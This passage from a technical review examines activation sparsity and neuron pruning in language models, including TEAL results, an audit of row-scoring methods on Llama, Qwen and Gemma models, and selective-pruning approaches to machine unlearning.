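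Larger models generally had higher critical sparsity, but whether they tolerate more sparsity depends on the measure. Liu and colleagues found that at 50 per cent sparsity, Llama-3-70B lost an average of 2.2 points over six tasks, compared with 4.7 for Llama-3-8B. However, its perplexity rose from 2.93 to 4.30, a loss increase of 0.38, three times the smaller model's. The larger model still chose nearly as many right answers, but it gave the actual next word much less probability. Luo and colleagues found almost no relation between size and sparsity in their own, much smaller models.

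Other teams have since rerun TEAL as a baseline, usually to show an improvement on it. *Prox* (2026) outperformed TEAL on ten models at 60 and 70 per cent sparsity. On Qwen3-8B at 60 per cent, for example, *Prox* scored 73.3 and TEAL scored 71.4. *TopK-Guided* (Agarwalla and Lin, 2026) improved on TEAL in Llama-2 and Llama-3 models by letting sparsity vary between blocks, with the largest gains at high sparsity.

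These reruns also show that the stated sparsity may differ from the actual sparsity. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) reports that TEAL's sparsity drifts from its target when the text differs from the calibration data, so *RoShift* (2026) reports the sparsity TEAL actually reached. *RoShift* also notes that the "TEAL" baseline in another method's public code removes a fixed number of the smallest values instead of using fixed thresholds.

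### What could explain the conflict

Song and colleagues did not include TEAL among their baselines, so the two sets of results come from different protocols.

| | Liu and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they zero | Single values entering every matrix in a block | Feed-forward neurons and whole attention heads |
| How they divide sparsity | Equally between blocks, unequally within them | Equally between layers |
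| How they choose | Thresholds fixed in advance | Ranking on each pass through the model |
| Prompt | First half or all of it dense | No exemption described |
| Main measures | Perplexity and mostly multiple-choice tests | BLEU on written answers |

Both papers used PIQA, so the choice of measure can't explain their conflicting results on it. It may explain some of the damage on TruthfulQA. In one example, about eating watermelon seeds, Song and colleagues describe the model's answer as still fluent and truthful after 10 per cent of neurons were removed, but its BLEU score fell from 6.7 to 1.7. Still, written answers seem more fragile than multiple-choice ones. On GSM8K, where the model writes out solutions to maths problems, TEAL reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 49.8 per cent to 43.8 per cent at 40 per cent sparsity and to 38.1 per cent at 50 per cent sparsity.

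Differences in how sparsity is divided across the model don't explain the conflict either. When Liu and colleagues set every matrix to 40 per cent sparsity, Llama-3-8B still scored 79.1 per cent on PIQA. Song and colleagues found that using a single threshold for all layers of Phi-2 did worse than giving each layer the same sparsity.

They may have ranked neurons by a less suitable vector. They describe measuring the output of each neuron's activation function, which in a gated layer is the gate alone. A small gate can multiply a large linear term, so ranking by the gate could remove neurons that matter. Liu and colleagues found that, in one layer of Llama-3-8B, thresholding by the gate caused more error at every sparsity than thresholding the layer's input. But CATS also uses the gate, and after it removed 46 per cent of Llama-3-8B's neurons, PIQA accuracy was still 79.8 per cent. So the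 choice of vector probably explains only a small part of the conflict.

Removing whole attention heads is a more plausible explanation for the performance loss. A head contains many dimensions, and averaging over them hides the small values. If all heads were about equally strong, the weakest 20 per cent would account for nearly 20 per cent of the squared norm, whereas the smallest 20 per cent of single Gaussian values account for 0.4 per cent. In Phi-2, removing 20 per cent of heads by magnitude reduced BLEU from 33.9 to 21.2. But removing 20 per cent of feed-forward neurons alone reduced it to 24.3, so removing heads can't be the whole explanation in Phi-2. Nobody has run the same comparison on Llama-3-8B with PIQA.

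How the two teams treat the prompt could matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues found that removing small values from all but the first few tokens of a text did about as much damage as removing them from the second half only. Removing them from those first tokens too did much more damage. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tokens that also carry massive activations. *La RoSA* (2025) found that values at the start of a text are far smaller than those TEAL's thresholds were set for. This is consistent with how normalisation shrinks the ordinary coordinates of a vector with massive activations. A fixed threshold would then remove almost all of those coordinates. Song and colleagues remove a fixed share of values instead, which would avoid this problem, but they may still have damaged the sink tokens. This is conjecture, since they report no test with the first tokens left dense.

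They may also not have chosen removals token by token, though this is untested. They apply one set of removals on each pass through the model. When a model writes an answer, each new token has its own pass, but on a multiple-choice test a single pass usually covers the whole question and a candidate answer. If all those tokens shared one set of removed neurons, a neuron whose activation was small on most of them would also be set to zero on the few where it was large.

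Liu and colleagues have some evidence that sharing one set of removals across several texts is harmful. They ranked the values entering a down matrix in Llama-2-7B by average magnitude across the texts. For the same error, they could remove about 60 per cent of the values with one text but only about 38 per cent with four. They note that as the number of texts grows, the method turns into ordinary pruning, which ranks neurons by average activation and removes the same ones for every input.

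## Ranking neurons by average activation in five language models

Eswar and colleagues tested this kind of pruning in Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and three Llama models: Llama-3.1-8B and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama-3.2. They scored units on calibration text, set a fixed share of them to zero on every input, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. They did not retrain the models, so the models could not relearn what pruning removed. This makes their audit the most direct recent test of whether a small average activation indicates that a unit is redundant.

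### Rows from every layer in one ranking

The unit in this audit is a row of a weight matrix, which holds the weights for one of the matrix's outputs. Zeroing a row therefore sets that output to zero on every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 rows, from seven matrices in each of 32 blocks. Two thirds of them are in the gate and up matrices of the feed-forward layers. Another 19 per cent write the results of attention and feed-forward layers to the residual stream, and the rest compute attention's queries, keys and values.

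A row is therefore only part of a neuron. *Multi-Objective Structured Pruning of LLMs for Latency and Model Size Optimization* (2026) removes a neuron's gate, up and outgoing weights together. Eswar and colleagues score the gate row and the up row separately, although zeroing either one silences the neuron, because its activation is the SiLU of the gate output multiplied by the up output, and SiLU of zero is zero. If a ranking selected 30 per cent of the gate rows and an unrelated 30 per cent of the up rows, it would silence 51 per cent of the neurons.

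Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows of all layers together and zeroed either the lowest-ranked $k$ per cent or the highest-ranked $k$ per cent. With a good ranking, lowest-first removal does little damage and highest-first removal does a lot. They call the difference between the two perplexities the validity gap:

$$\text{gap}=\text{perplexity}_{\text{highest }k\%\text{ removed}}-\text{perplexity}_{\text{lowest }k\%\text{ removed}}.$$

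Removing large sets of neurons also avoids a measurement problem, since the effect of removing one neuron can be too small to measure reliably. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) reports that removing one neuron from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model typically changed the loss by 0.000024, less than the 0.0001 that rounding alone could produce. Importance scores from two halves of the calibration data had a rank correlation of 0.06 for single neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100. In 45 of 50 such groups, removing the whole group raised the loss even though the separate effects of its members added up to a decrease. Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons, but the single-neuron measurements could also share a small bias, since the effects are so far below the possible rounding error.

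### Seven ways to score a row

| Score | How it ranks a row |
|---|---|
| Random | By a random number, with perplexity averaged over three draws |
| Weight magnitude | By the mean absolute weight in the row |
| Row-summed Wanda | By each absolute weight times the RMS of its input, summed over the row |
| Mean activation | By the mean absolute value of the row's output |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | By the share of the output passed back to the row |
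| Integrated gradients (IG) | By the gradient averaged along a path from zero, times the distance |
| Consensus | By the average of the row's ranks under LRP and IG |

The last three are attribution scores. LRP starts from the model's prediction and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it so that the total stays roughly the same. IG computes the gradient at 16 points between zero and the actual values, which fixes a weakness of plain gradient times activation. In the earlier example, a neuron had zero gradient, but removing it raised the loss by $(wa)^2$. Averaging the gradient over the path from 0 to $a$ and multiplying by $a$ gives a score of exactly that magnitude. Eswar and colleagues did not test plain gradient times activation.

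### What happened to Llama-3.1-8B

The intact model has a perplexity of 10.6. The table gives its perplexity after lowest-first removal.

| Score | 5% removed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,647 | 40,100 | 420,000 | 762,286 |
| Weight magnitude | 91,800 | 2,190,000 | 892,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Row-summed Wanda | 77,800 | 20,000 | 149,000 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 4,175 | 8,689 | 42,800 | 139,874 |
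| LRP | 71.3 | 219 | 340 | 830 |
| IG | 13.3 | 18.3 | 39.0 | 97.8 |
| Consensus | 12.6 | 16.2 | 30.0 | 66.1 |

Removing the 10 per cent of neurons with the lowest mean activation cut Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight question-answering and reasoning tests from 67 per cent to 28 per cent, about what guessing achieves. Removing the 10 per cent ranked lowest by IG or by the consensus left accuracy at 58 per cent. With the lowest 30 per cent by mean activation removed, the model's perplexity was slightly worse than the roughly 128,000 it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

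The validity gap makes this difference look much smaller than it is. At 30 per cent, the gap is 790,875 for mean activation and about 1.54 million for the consensus. The second gap is only twice the first, but the perplexities after lowest-first removal differ by a factor of 2,000. Nearly all of each gap comes from highest-first removal, which wrecks the model under either score. The perplexity after lowest-first removal is therefore the relevant number for redundancy.

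By that standard, none of the seven scores identified a redundant 30 per cent. Pruning by the consensus still multiplied perplexity by six and left accuracy at 39 per cent. Removing whole units doesn't always do this much damage. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) reports that the 2SSP method brought the same model to 25 per cent sparsity with a perplexity of 12, compared with 6.4 for the intact model in that test. The two experiments remove different units and measure perplexity differently, so they don't show which method is better for selecting what to remove.

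One further result suggests that a large redundant set exists. Eswar and colleagues zeroed the rows that LRP and IG both placed in their lowest 30 per cent, and perplexity rose only to 10.73. Their other figures suggest that these were about a fifth of all rows. But those figures also imply that the set included every row in the consensus's lowest 5 per cent, and zeroing those alone raised perplexity to 12.6. Either zeroing the additional rows happened to undo some of the damage or the two experiments selected different rows, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

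### Whether mean activation beats chance

The other four models also failed when they lost the lowest 30 per cent of rows by mean activation.

| Model | Intact | Random | Mean activation | Row-summed Wanda | LRP | IG | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 548,318 | 93,828 | 359,248 | 288 | 603 | 149 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 101,662 | 89,751 | 347,227 | 599 | 993 | 120 |
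| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 7.2 million | 65,913 | 19.5 million | 724 | 229 | 187 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.0 | 3.2 billion | 188 million | 907,000 | 514 | 135 | 141 |

When 30 per cent of neurons are removed, ranking them by mean activation gives lower perplexity than random removal in all five models, but none of the resulting models can do anything useful. Smaller removals give a fairer comparison. The audit also contains two estimates of chance performance, because zeroing either the "lowest" or the "highest" rows of a random ranking means zeroing random rows.

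| Model | Random 5%, two estimates | Lowest 5% by mean activation | Random 10%, two estimates | Lowest 10% by mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 993 and 15,100 | 430 | 11,400 and 13,900 | 2,180 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 419 and 882 | 495 | 7,085 and 9,042 | 1,855 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,647 and 101 | 4,175 | 40,100 and 22,600 | 8,689 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 and 91 | 304 | 373 and 3,240 | 18,600 |
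| Gemma-3-12B | 34.5 and 44 | 19.0 | 204 and 1,567 | 19.0 |

When 10 per cent of rows are removed, mean activation does better than chance in the three Llama models and Gemma, but much worse than chance in Qwen. At 15 per cent, it is worse than both random estimates in the two smaller Llama models, and at 20 per cent it is worse by a factor of over ten million in Gemma. Mean activation therefore gives some information about which rows are safe to remove, but it is unreliable, and only in Gemma is it ever enough to keep the model working.

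Gemma's perplexity is unchanged at 5 and 10 per cent, which would be the best result in the audit if the removed rows came from the language model. They may instead come from Gemma 3 12B's image encoder. Eswar and colleagues list 38 blocks and 499 weight matrices for Gemma, but the other four models have exactly seven matrices per block, which would give Gemma only 266. If the audit counted the encoder's rows, text would never activate them, so mean activation would rank them lowest and zeroing them would change nothing. Row-summed Wanda would also rank them lowest, and it too left perplexity at 19.0. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't account for why LRP and IG failed to put the same rows first. A list of the removed rows would settle the question.

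High averages are much more informative than low ones. Zeroing the 5 per cent of neurons with the highest mean activation raised perplexity to at least 57,600 in every model, while zeroing a random 5 per cent never raised it above 15,100. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can depend completely on a few huge activations. An engineer could use mean activation to decide which rows to protect, but the model also needs many of the rows with small averages.

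### A stable ranking of the wrong thing

Researchers often check a score by computing it on different samples and comparing the rankings. In Llama-3.1-8B, mean activation gave nearly the same ranking from 8 calibration texts as from 128, with a Spearman correlation of 0.994. The correlation was 0.965 for IG, 0.913 for LRP and 0.9998 for row-summed Wanda, though row-summed Wanda did worse than mean activation at finding safe rows.

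The sets of removed rows show the same pattern. The lowest-ranked 30 per cent of rows from 8 texts and from 128 had an overlap of 0.93 under mean activation and 0.63 under LRP, where overlap is the number of rows in both sets divided by the number in either. LRP's choices changed more with the sample, but its perplexity was far lower with both, at 1,092 with 8 texts and 830 with 128, compared with 190,640 and 139,874 for mean activation.

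Stability shows only that the sample is large enough to estimate a quantity precisely. Ranking rows by their position in the file would be perfectly stable, but it would not measure importance. A ranking based on averages over thousands of tokens settles quickly, especially when some rows have outputs many times larger than others, because small errors in the averages can't reverse their order.

This also answers the objection that the audit's 128 short texts are too few, since more text of the same kind would barely change the ranking by mean activation. The source of the text made little difference either. Rankings from Wikipedia and from general web text correlated at 0.993. The objection still holds for rows that matter only for rare features. Both the calibration text and a test of average perplexity can miss these rows, as they can miss the rarely firing neurons discussed earlier.

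### Objections to zeroing and to the Wanda score

Zeroing a row removes its average contribution as well as its variation. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023) ranks channels by how much they vary and adds a bias to compensate for the removed ones. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) calculates such a bias from the channels' mean activations. Eswar and colleagues make no such correction, so a row whose output was almost constant could look more important than it is.

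The correction should help every score, but it may help mean activation less than expected. A row's signed mean can't be larger in size than its mean absolute activation, so zeroing the lowest-scoring rows removes only small constants. These can still matter in a matrix whose outputs are all small. Zeroing also favours IG, because IG measures importance relative to zero, the same value the test inserts. Replacing rows with their means would show how much of IG's advantage depends on that match.

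The result for Wanda is weak evidence about the original method. Its designers compared weights feeding the same output, whereas the audit adds the scores in each row and compares the totals across the whole model. As shown earlier, this total is an upper bound on the row's RMS output, so it should behave like activation magnitude. In Llama-3.1-8B its correlation with mean activation was 0.88. Eswar and colleagues also stress that removing the 30 per cent of neurons with the lowest totals did more damage than removing the highest 30 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. But all four perplexities are close to or worse than those of uniform guessing, so their order probably means little.

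Eswar and colleagues' definition suggests that they measured the output of the matrix. If so, their score for gate rows ignores the SiLU that follows. A gate row that outputs −10 on every token has a large mean absolute activation, but the SiLU maps −10 to almost zero, so zeroing the row would change almost nothing. Pruning by mean activation would keep this row and might remove one that the model uses.

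### How much depends on the layer

A more serious objection is that a single ranking for the whole model can favor matrices with larger outputs. If the rows of one matrix have average outputs between 0.01 and 0.05, and those of another between 1 and 5, pruning by this ranking removes every row of the first matrix before any row of the second, even if half the rows in each are useless. Since outputs can be rescaled without changing the function the model computes, this difference in size need not reflect importance.

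The audit's controls suggest that this matters a great deal. For each attribution score, Eswar and colleagues counted the rows removed from each layer, then removed the same number from that layer at random. The table gives perplexity at 30 per cent removal.

| Rows removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows from the whole model | 762,286 | 7.2 million |
| Random rows, with IG's number per layer | 1,301 | 3,239 |
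| IG's own choice | 97.8 | 229 |
| Random rows, with LRP's number per layer | 459 | 649 |
| LRP's own choice | 830 | 724 |

LRP's choice of rows did slightly worse than a random choice from the same layers, so its whole advantage over random removal came from how many rows it removed from each layer. IG chose rows well within layers, but 70 to 75 per cent of its advantage over random removal, measured in loss rather than perplexity, also came from how many it removed from each layer.

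One control pruned the same number of rows from each layer as LRP but chose them at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gave a perplexity of 459, while pruning by mean activation gave 139,874. Mean activation could therefore rank rows well within each layer and still fail this badly by pruning too many rows from the wrong layers.

Their analysis of dangerous mistakes supports the same conclusion. In Llama-3.2-1B, they divided the rows that each score would remove into about 32 groups and called a group dangerous if removing it more than doubled perplexity. Mean activation marked four dangerous groups as safe. These contained 39,782 rows, or 35 per cent of the rows it selected, so its removals were concentrated in a few places. The consensus and IG marked no dangerous groups as safe, and LRP marked one, containing about 1,100 rows.

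Ranking by mean activation is most likely to remove rows from the matrices that write to the residual stream. The stream adds up the outputs of 64 layers and its typical values were only about 0.2 in LLaMA2-7B, so each layer's contribution is probably small. Yet Eswar and colleagues report that the rows most critical for language modelling are concentrated in the down matrices, which write the feed-forward output. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 5 per cent of all rows is enough to delete every row that writes to the stream in eight of the 32 blocks, which would disconnect those blocks. If mean activation removed rows in a similar pattern, that would be enough to explain its collapse at 5 per cent. At 30 per cent, its choices in the attention layers also overlapped with LRP's by only 0.008, compared with about 0.18 for two unrelated choices, as we would expect if the two scores were removing most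 of their rows from different matrices.

For the same reason, the audit can't show that superposition causes the failure. Eswar and colleagues did not measure features or interference, and a difference in scale between matrices would produce the same collapse even if every feature had its own neuron.

Engineers who prune by activation often avoid comparing raw averages between layers. *SPQ* (2026) scores feed-forward neurons by mean activation and gives each layer its own pruning ratio. *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025) divides activation size and weight size by their respective maximums in the layer, averages the two results, and removes the lowest 30 per cent within each layer. The 2023 fluctuation method standardises its scores before comparing them between layers. The audit is strong evidence against ranking raw averages across a whole model,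 but not against these methods.

Ranking rows within each matrix would separate the two explanations. The test could remove as many rows from each matrix as LRP does, but choose those with the smallest mean activation. The control, which chose the same number at random, had a perplexity of 459 in Llama-3.1-8B. A much lower perplexity would mean that small averages identify the less important rows of a matrix, while a similar one would mean that they carry no useful information even within a matrix. Removing the same share of rows from every matrix would test the rule engineers are more likely to use.

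## Removing a capability by comparing activations on two datasets

Interpretability researchers often infer a neuron's function from the size of its activations. If a neuron is very active on computer code and hardly active on prose, they conclude that the model uses it for code and could handle prose without it. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) bases a machine unlearning method on this inference. Machine unlearning removes a capability or information from a trained model without training a new one.

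### Four statistics and a ratio

The method needs one dataset that shows the capability to remove and another that shows what the model should retain. Pochinkov and Schoots measure a neuron's importance on each dataset with one of four statistics: the mean absolute value, RMS or standard deviation, all defined earlier, or frequency. Frequency is the share of tokens on which the activation is positive, so for a ReLU neuron it is one minus the share of zeros. They chose these statistics because most neurons stay near zero on most inputs, and they assume that an activation of zero carries no information.

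A neuron's score is the ratio of its two importances:

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{I_i(D_{\text{forget}})}{I_i(D_{\text{retain}})+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They compute the scores from 100,000 token predictions, delete the 2 per cent of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, and test the model on both datasets. Then they recompute the scores in the pruned model, because other neurons may have taken over the work of the deleted ones, and repeat. After 50 steps no feed-forward neurons are left. Scoring the neurons only once worked about as well in the early steps. In the later ones, further deletions sometimes improved performance on the capability they were trying to remove.

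### What the pruned models lost

Pochinkov and Schoots tested three families of language models (OPT, Galactica and Pythia) with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters, as well as RoBERTa, which fills in masked words, and image transformers. In the main test, they tried to reduce the models' performance on code from GitHub while preserving it on the Pile, a large collection of general text from which they had removed the GitHub files.

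In OPT-6.7B, when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5 per cent, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35 per cent. When accuracy on general text had fallen by 20 per cent, accuracy on code had fallen by about 80 per cent. When perplexity on general text had doubled, perplexity on code had risen 64-fold, which means that loss had increased six times as much on code as on general text.

They also pruned attention neurons. Each is one coordinate of the vector that an attention head computes from earlier tokens, before the output weights map it into the residual stream, so it is strictly a dimension rather than a neuron. The table gives the largest gap between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text.

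| Model | Gap after pruning feed-forward neurons | Gap after pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 points | 28.4 points |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 points | 41.7 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 points | 46.6 points |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 points | 41.5 points |

Mean absolute value was the most reliable statistic for both feed-forward and attention neurons. The choice of statistic hardly mattered for OPT's feed-forward neurons but mattered a lot for Galactica's. Frequency was not used for attention neurons, whose activations can be negative. When the task was reversed, so that the models had to forget general text and retain code, mean absolute value was no longer the best statistic for feed-forward neurons, and some ways of pruning attention neurons did worse than random removal.

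Pythia is the only one of these models that was trained without dropout and the only one in which feed-forward neurons had no advantage. This surprised Pochinkov and Schoots, who had expected dropout to make networks more redundant and so harder to separate. They cite earlier evidence that dropout suppresses superposition. If that explains the result, their method works best on models with the least superposition. But the models also differ in training data and design, so comparing four of them can't show whether dropout is the cause.

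The method's success also depends on how similar the two datasets are. Removing a model's ability in Python while retaining code in general was harder than removing code while retaining general text. But image models could lose the ability to recognise birds and still classify other images well. One image classifier's accuracy on the class "rocket" fell from 93.9 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8 to 89.4 per cent.

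The method can also fail abruptly. To make Llama-2-7B less toxic, Pochinkov and Schoots compared its activations on toxic and civil comments, then removed 0.5 per cent of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5 per cent of its attention neurons. Perplexity rose only from 7.90 to 7.94, and none of 1,000 sampled outputs counted as toxic, compared with 1.5 per cent before. After a second pruning step of the same size, perplexity exceeded 100,000. They found no such jump when they pruned only attention neurons, and they suspect that the second step removed feed-forward neurons with very large activations.

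Neurons that produce massive activations would fit that description, and a difference in text length could give them a high score. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1,000 on the first token of each comment and almost zero elsewhere. Its average activation would be about 20 over a 50-token comment and 10 over a 100-token comment. If the toxic comments were half as long as the civil ones, the neuron would score 2 and look specialised for toxicity. This is conjecture, but comparing texts of equal length would test it.

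### Why a ratio helps and where it fails

A ratio solves the rescaling problem because it compares a neuron only with itself. Multiplying a neuron's activations by $c$ multiplies their mean absolute value, RMS and standard deviation by $c$ on both datasets, so $c$ cancels. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on general text has a ratio of 3, even if we divide its activations by 100. The ratio also avoids comparing raw averages between layers, a comparison that probably caused much of the damage when Eswar and colleagues pruned by mean activation.

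The constant $\epsilon$ must be tiny for this to work. If it were 0.01, the same neuron would score 2.9 before the division and 0.5 after it.

Selective pruning tests whether the model can do without a neuron on one dataset if the neuron is much more active on another. A neuron with large activations on general text gets a high score if its activations on code are much larger, and a neuron that is almost inactive on both datasets may get a low score. The method's success is therefore not evidence that neurons with small activations are redundant.

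That inference assumes that a unit of activation matters equally on both datasets. To first order, the damage from removing a neuron is its activation times the gradient, so

$$\frac{\text{damage on forget data}}{\text{damage on retain data}}\approx\frac{a_{\text{forget}}}{a_{\text{retain}}}\times\frac{g_{\text{forget}}}{g_{\text{retain}}}.$$

The score includes only the first fraction. If a neuron carries different features on the two datasets, the second fraction can be far from 1.

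In a hypothetical example, two neurons feed two outputs. Only the first output matters on code, and only the second matters on prose. Each neuron is active on a tenth of the tokens in each dataset. The shared neuron carries a code feature with activation 2, which the first output multiplies by ½, and a prose feature with activation ½, which the second output multiplies by 2. It therefore contributes 1 to the output that matters on each dataset, as in the asymmetric superposition that Elhage and colleagues found. The code-only neuron also has activation 2 on code and a weight of ½ to the first output. Its activation on prose is 1, but it has no connection to the second output.

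| Neuron | Activation on code | Activation on prose | Score | Squared error added on code | Squared error added on prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2 | ½ | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Code-only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The method deletes the shared neuron first, although deleting the code-only neuron would remove just as much coding ability without affecting prose. Mean absolute value, RMS and standard deviation all give these scores, while frequency gives both neurons a score of 1. Multiplying the activations by the length of the outgoing weights wouldn't help, because that length is the same on both datasets and cancels out. A gradient would distinguish the two neurons, since the shared neuron's prose activation is four times smaller but its effect on the output per unit of activation is four times larger.

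Deleting the shared neuron damages the model's prose, while keeping it preserves some coding ability. Even a perfect score couldn't separate these two functions, so an engineer can only accept one of these effects or change the neuron's weights.

### What small is measured from

All of this except the standard deviation uses zero as the baseline. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, by Pochinkov and two other researchers, examined how attention neurons' activations are distributed. Most have a roughly symmetric distribution centred on zero. A minority peak elsewhere, and some have two peaks, neither at zero. The paper proposes that each neuron has a default value, usually zero, and departs from it when the input contains a feature the neuron responds to.

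In attention layers with biases, such as OPT's, the zero point of a neuron's activation is as arbitrary as its scale. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so adding a constant $c$ to a neuron's value at every token adds $c$ to its activation. Subtracting $c$ times the neuron's outgoing weights from the output bias then restores the layer's original function. A ratio of mean absolute values doesn't correct for this shift.

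For example, suppose a neuron rests at 3 and drops to 0 when it detects a feature, which happens on 20 per cent of code tokens and 1 per cent of prose tokens. Its mean absolute value is 2.4 on code and 2.97 on prose, so it scores 0.8 and looks slightly more useful for prose. Its average distance from the resting value is 0.6 on code and 0.03 on prose, a ratio of 20. The standard deviation is also higher on code, with a ratio of 4. Because the neuron signals the feature by dropping to 0, zero ablation would signal to the next layer that the feature is present on every token.

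The researchers found a neuron's resting value by sorting its activations into narrow bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest one. They then replaced the neuron's activation with this value, a method they called peak ablation. They compared it with mean and zero ablation by removing randomly chosen attention neurons from four models, repeating each test with three random selections. The table gives accuracy with half the attention neurons removed.

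| Model | Intact | Peak value | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 55.05% | 44.54% | 42.39% | 41.77% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.05% | 51.30% | 49.71% | 48.03% |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.04% | 52.55% | 51.10% | 48.69% |
| Vision transformer | 80.32% | 47.72% | 48.65% | 48.65% |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three language models. The evidence is clearest for Mistral, because in OPT the results for zero ablation varied between selections by about as much as the two methods differed. In the vision transformer, the choice of ablation method made no significant difference. With 90 per cent removed, zero ablation did less damage than peak ablation in RoBERTa, leaving 11.2 per cent accuracy compared with 6.4 per cent.

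The choice of replacement value therefore matters, but only moderately, probably because most of these neurons rest near zero. Half of OPT's attention neurons look about three percentage points more important under zero ablation than under peak ablation. Since the researchers removed neurons at random, the experiment doesn't test whether neurons that stay close to their resting values are the redundant ones. Removing neurons in order of their average distance from the peak would test that directly.

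Pochinkov and Schoots had earlier tried to compensate for deleted attention neurons by adding the neurons' mean contribution on the retain data to the output bias, but they report that this did not work well in early tests. But their goal was to damage one capability, and a replacement that preserves more of the model's function may also preserve some of that capability.

### Unlearning in models that read text and images

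Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adapted selective pruning to models that take both images and text. Their method, MANU, keeps the forget-to-retain ratio and uses importance measures with similar names, but it redefines them. Its "absolute importance", for example, is

$$\frac{|\bar z_{\text{image}}-\bar z_{\text{text}}|}{\bar z_{\text{image}}+\bar z_{\text{text}}+\epsilon},$$

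where $\bar z_{\text{image}}$ is the neuron's mean absolute activation on images with text and $\bar z_{\text{text}}$ is the same for text alone. This measures how differently a neuron responds to the two kinds of input. Averages of 3 and 1 give 0.5, and so do averages of 0.003 and 0.001 if $\epsilon$ is negligible, but averages of 4 and 4 give 0.

MANU adds up four such measures before taking the ratio, and three of them are differences of this kind. A neuron that responds equally strongly to a person's photograph and to a written description of them would score close to zero on those three, although it seems an obvious one to delete. Only the variance-based measure would count in favour of deleting it.

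The researchers tested MANU on models trained to answer questions about 500 invented people, some of whom the models then had to forget. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions when it had to forget a tenth of the people.

| Neurons pruned | People to forget | People to retain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 46.7% |
| 2% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| 5% | 37.8% | 41.6% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 34.2% |

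The first 2 per cent of neurons pruned look fairly specific to the people the model should forget. Pruning another 8 per cent lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on those people and by 10.7 points on everyone else. The comparison methods were mostly forms of retraining and did not include random pruning, so it is unclear how much the scores contributed to the initial selectivity.

*Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2025) compares MANU with MIP-Editor, an attribution-based method. MIP-Editor searches through the layers for a path of influential neurons, using gradients for text and squared gradients for images. It sets those neurons to zero, then retrains them to recover performance on the retain data and scramble the model's representation of the forget data. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on questions about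 images.

| Method | People to forget | People to retain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 37.7% |
| MANU | 36.0% | 34.5% |
| MIP-Editor | 4.8% | 58.2% |
| MIP-Editor without retraining | 43.6% | 46.0% |
| MIP-Editor with a simple activation score | 2.4% | 2.1% |

MIP-Editor does far better than MANU, but its score for choosing neurons doesn't explain the whole difference. Without retraining, its deletions removed no knowledge of the people to forget, and accuracy rose on both groups. Retraining on the retain data probably also explains why the model answers more of the retain questions after the full method than it did originally. The last row compares the scores better, because only the way of choosing neurons changed. Choosing neurons by activation ruined the model on both groups, so the activation score failed to find neurons specific to either.

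In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero, without retraining the model. The quality of its written answers peaked at about 512 neurons per layer when they chose neurons by attribution, but approached that level only at about 8,000 when they used MANU-style scores for individual neurons. This suggests that attribution is better at finding neurons the model needs, but it is little evidence about raw activation size, since most of MANU's score measures differences between kinds of input.

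A later comparison makes the advantage look smaller. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten unlearning methods on the same benchmark under one protocol and combined several measures of forgetting into a score where higher is better. MANU scored 0.684, slightly below the 0.687 of the model before any unlearning, and MIP-Editor scored 0.717. However, a model that had never been trained on the people to be forgotten scored only 0.696, so the score barely distinguishes it from a model that had.

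Chen and colleagues also tested how well each measure distinguishes models trained on the target information from models that never saw it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, multiple-choice accuracy scored 0.604 and a measure of word overlap with the correct answer scored 0.910. MANU's multiple-choice results are therefore weak evidence that the neurons it deleted held the information, and its word-overlap results deserve more weight. When MANU pruned 2 per cent of LLaVA's neurons, a similar measure, which scored 0.870 in the same test, fell from 0.594 to 0.503 for the people to forget and from 0.582 to 0.538 for the others. By this measure the pruning was still selective, but the drop was only about twice as large for the people to forget.

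## What pruning does to features and to entangled neurons

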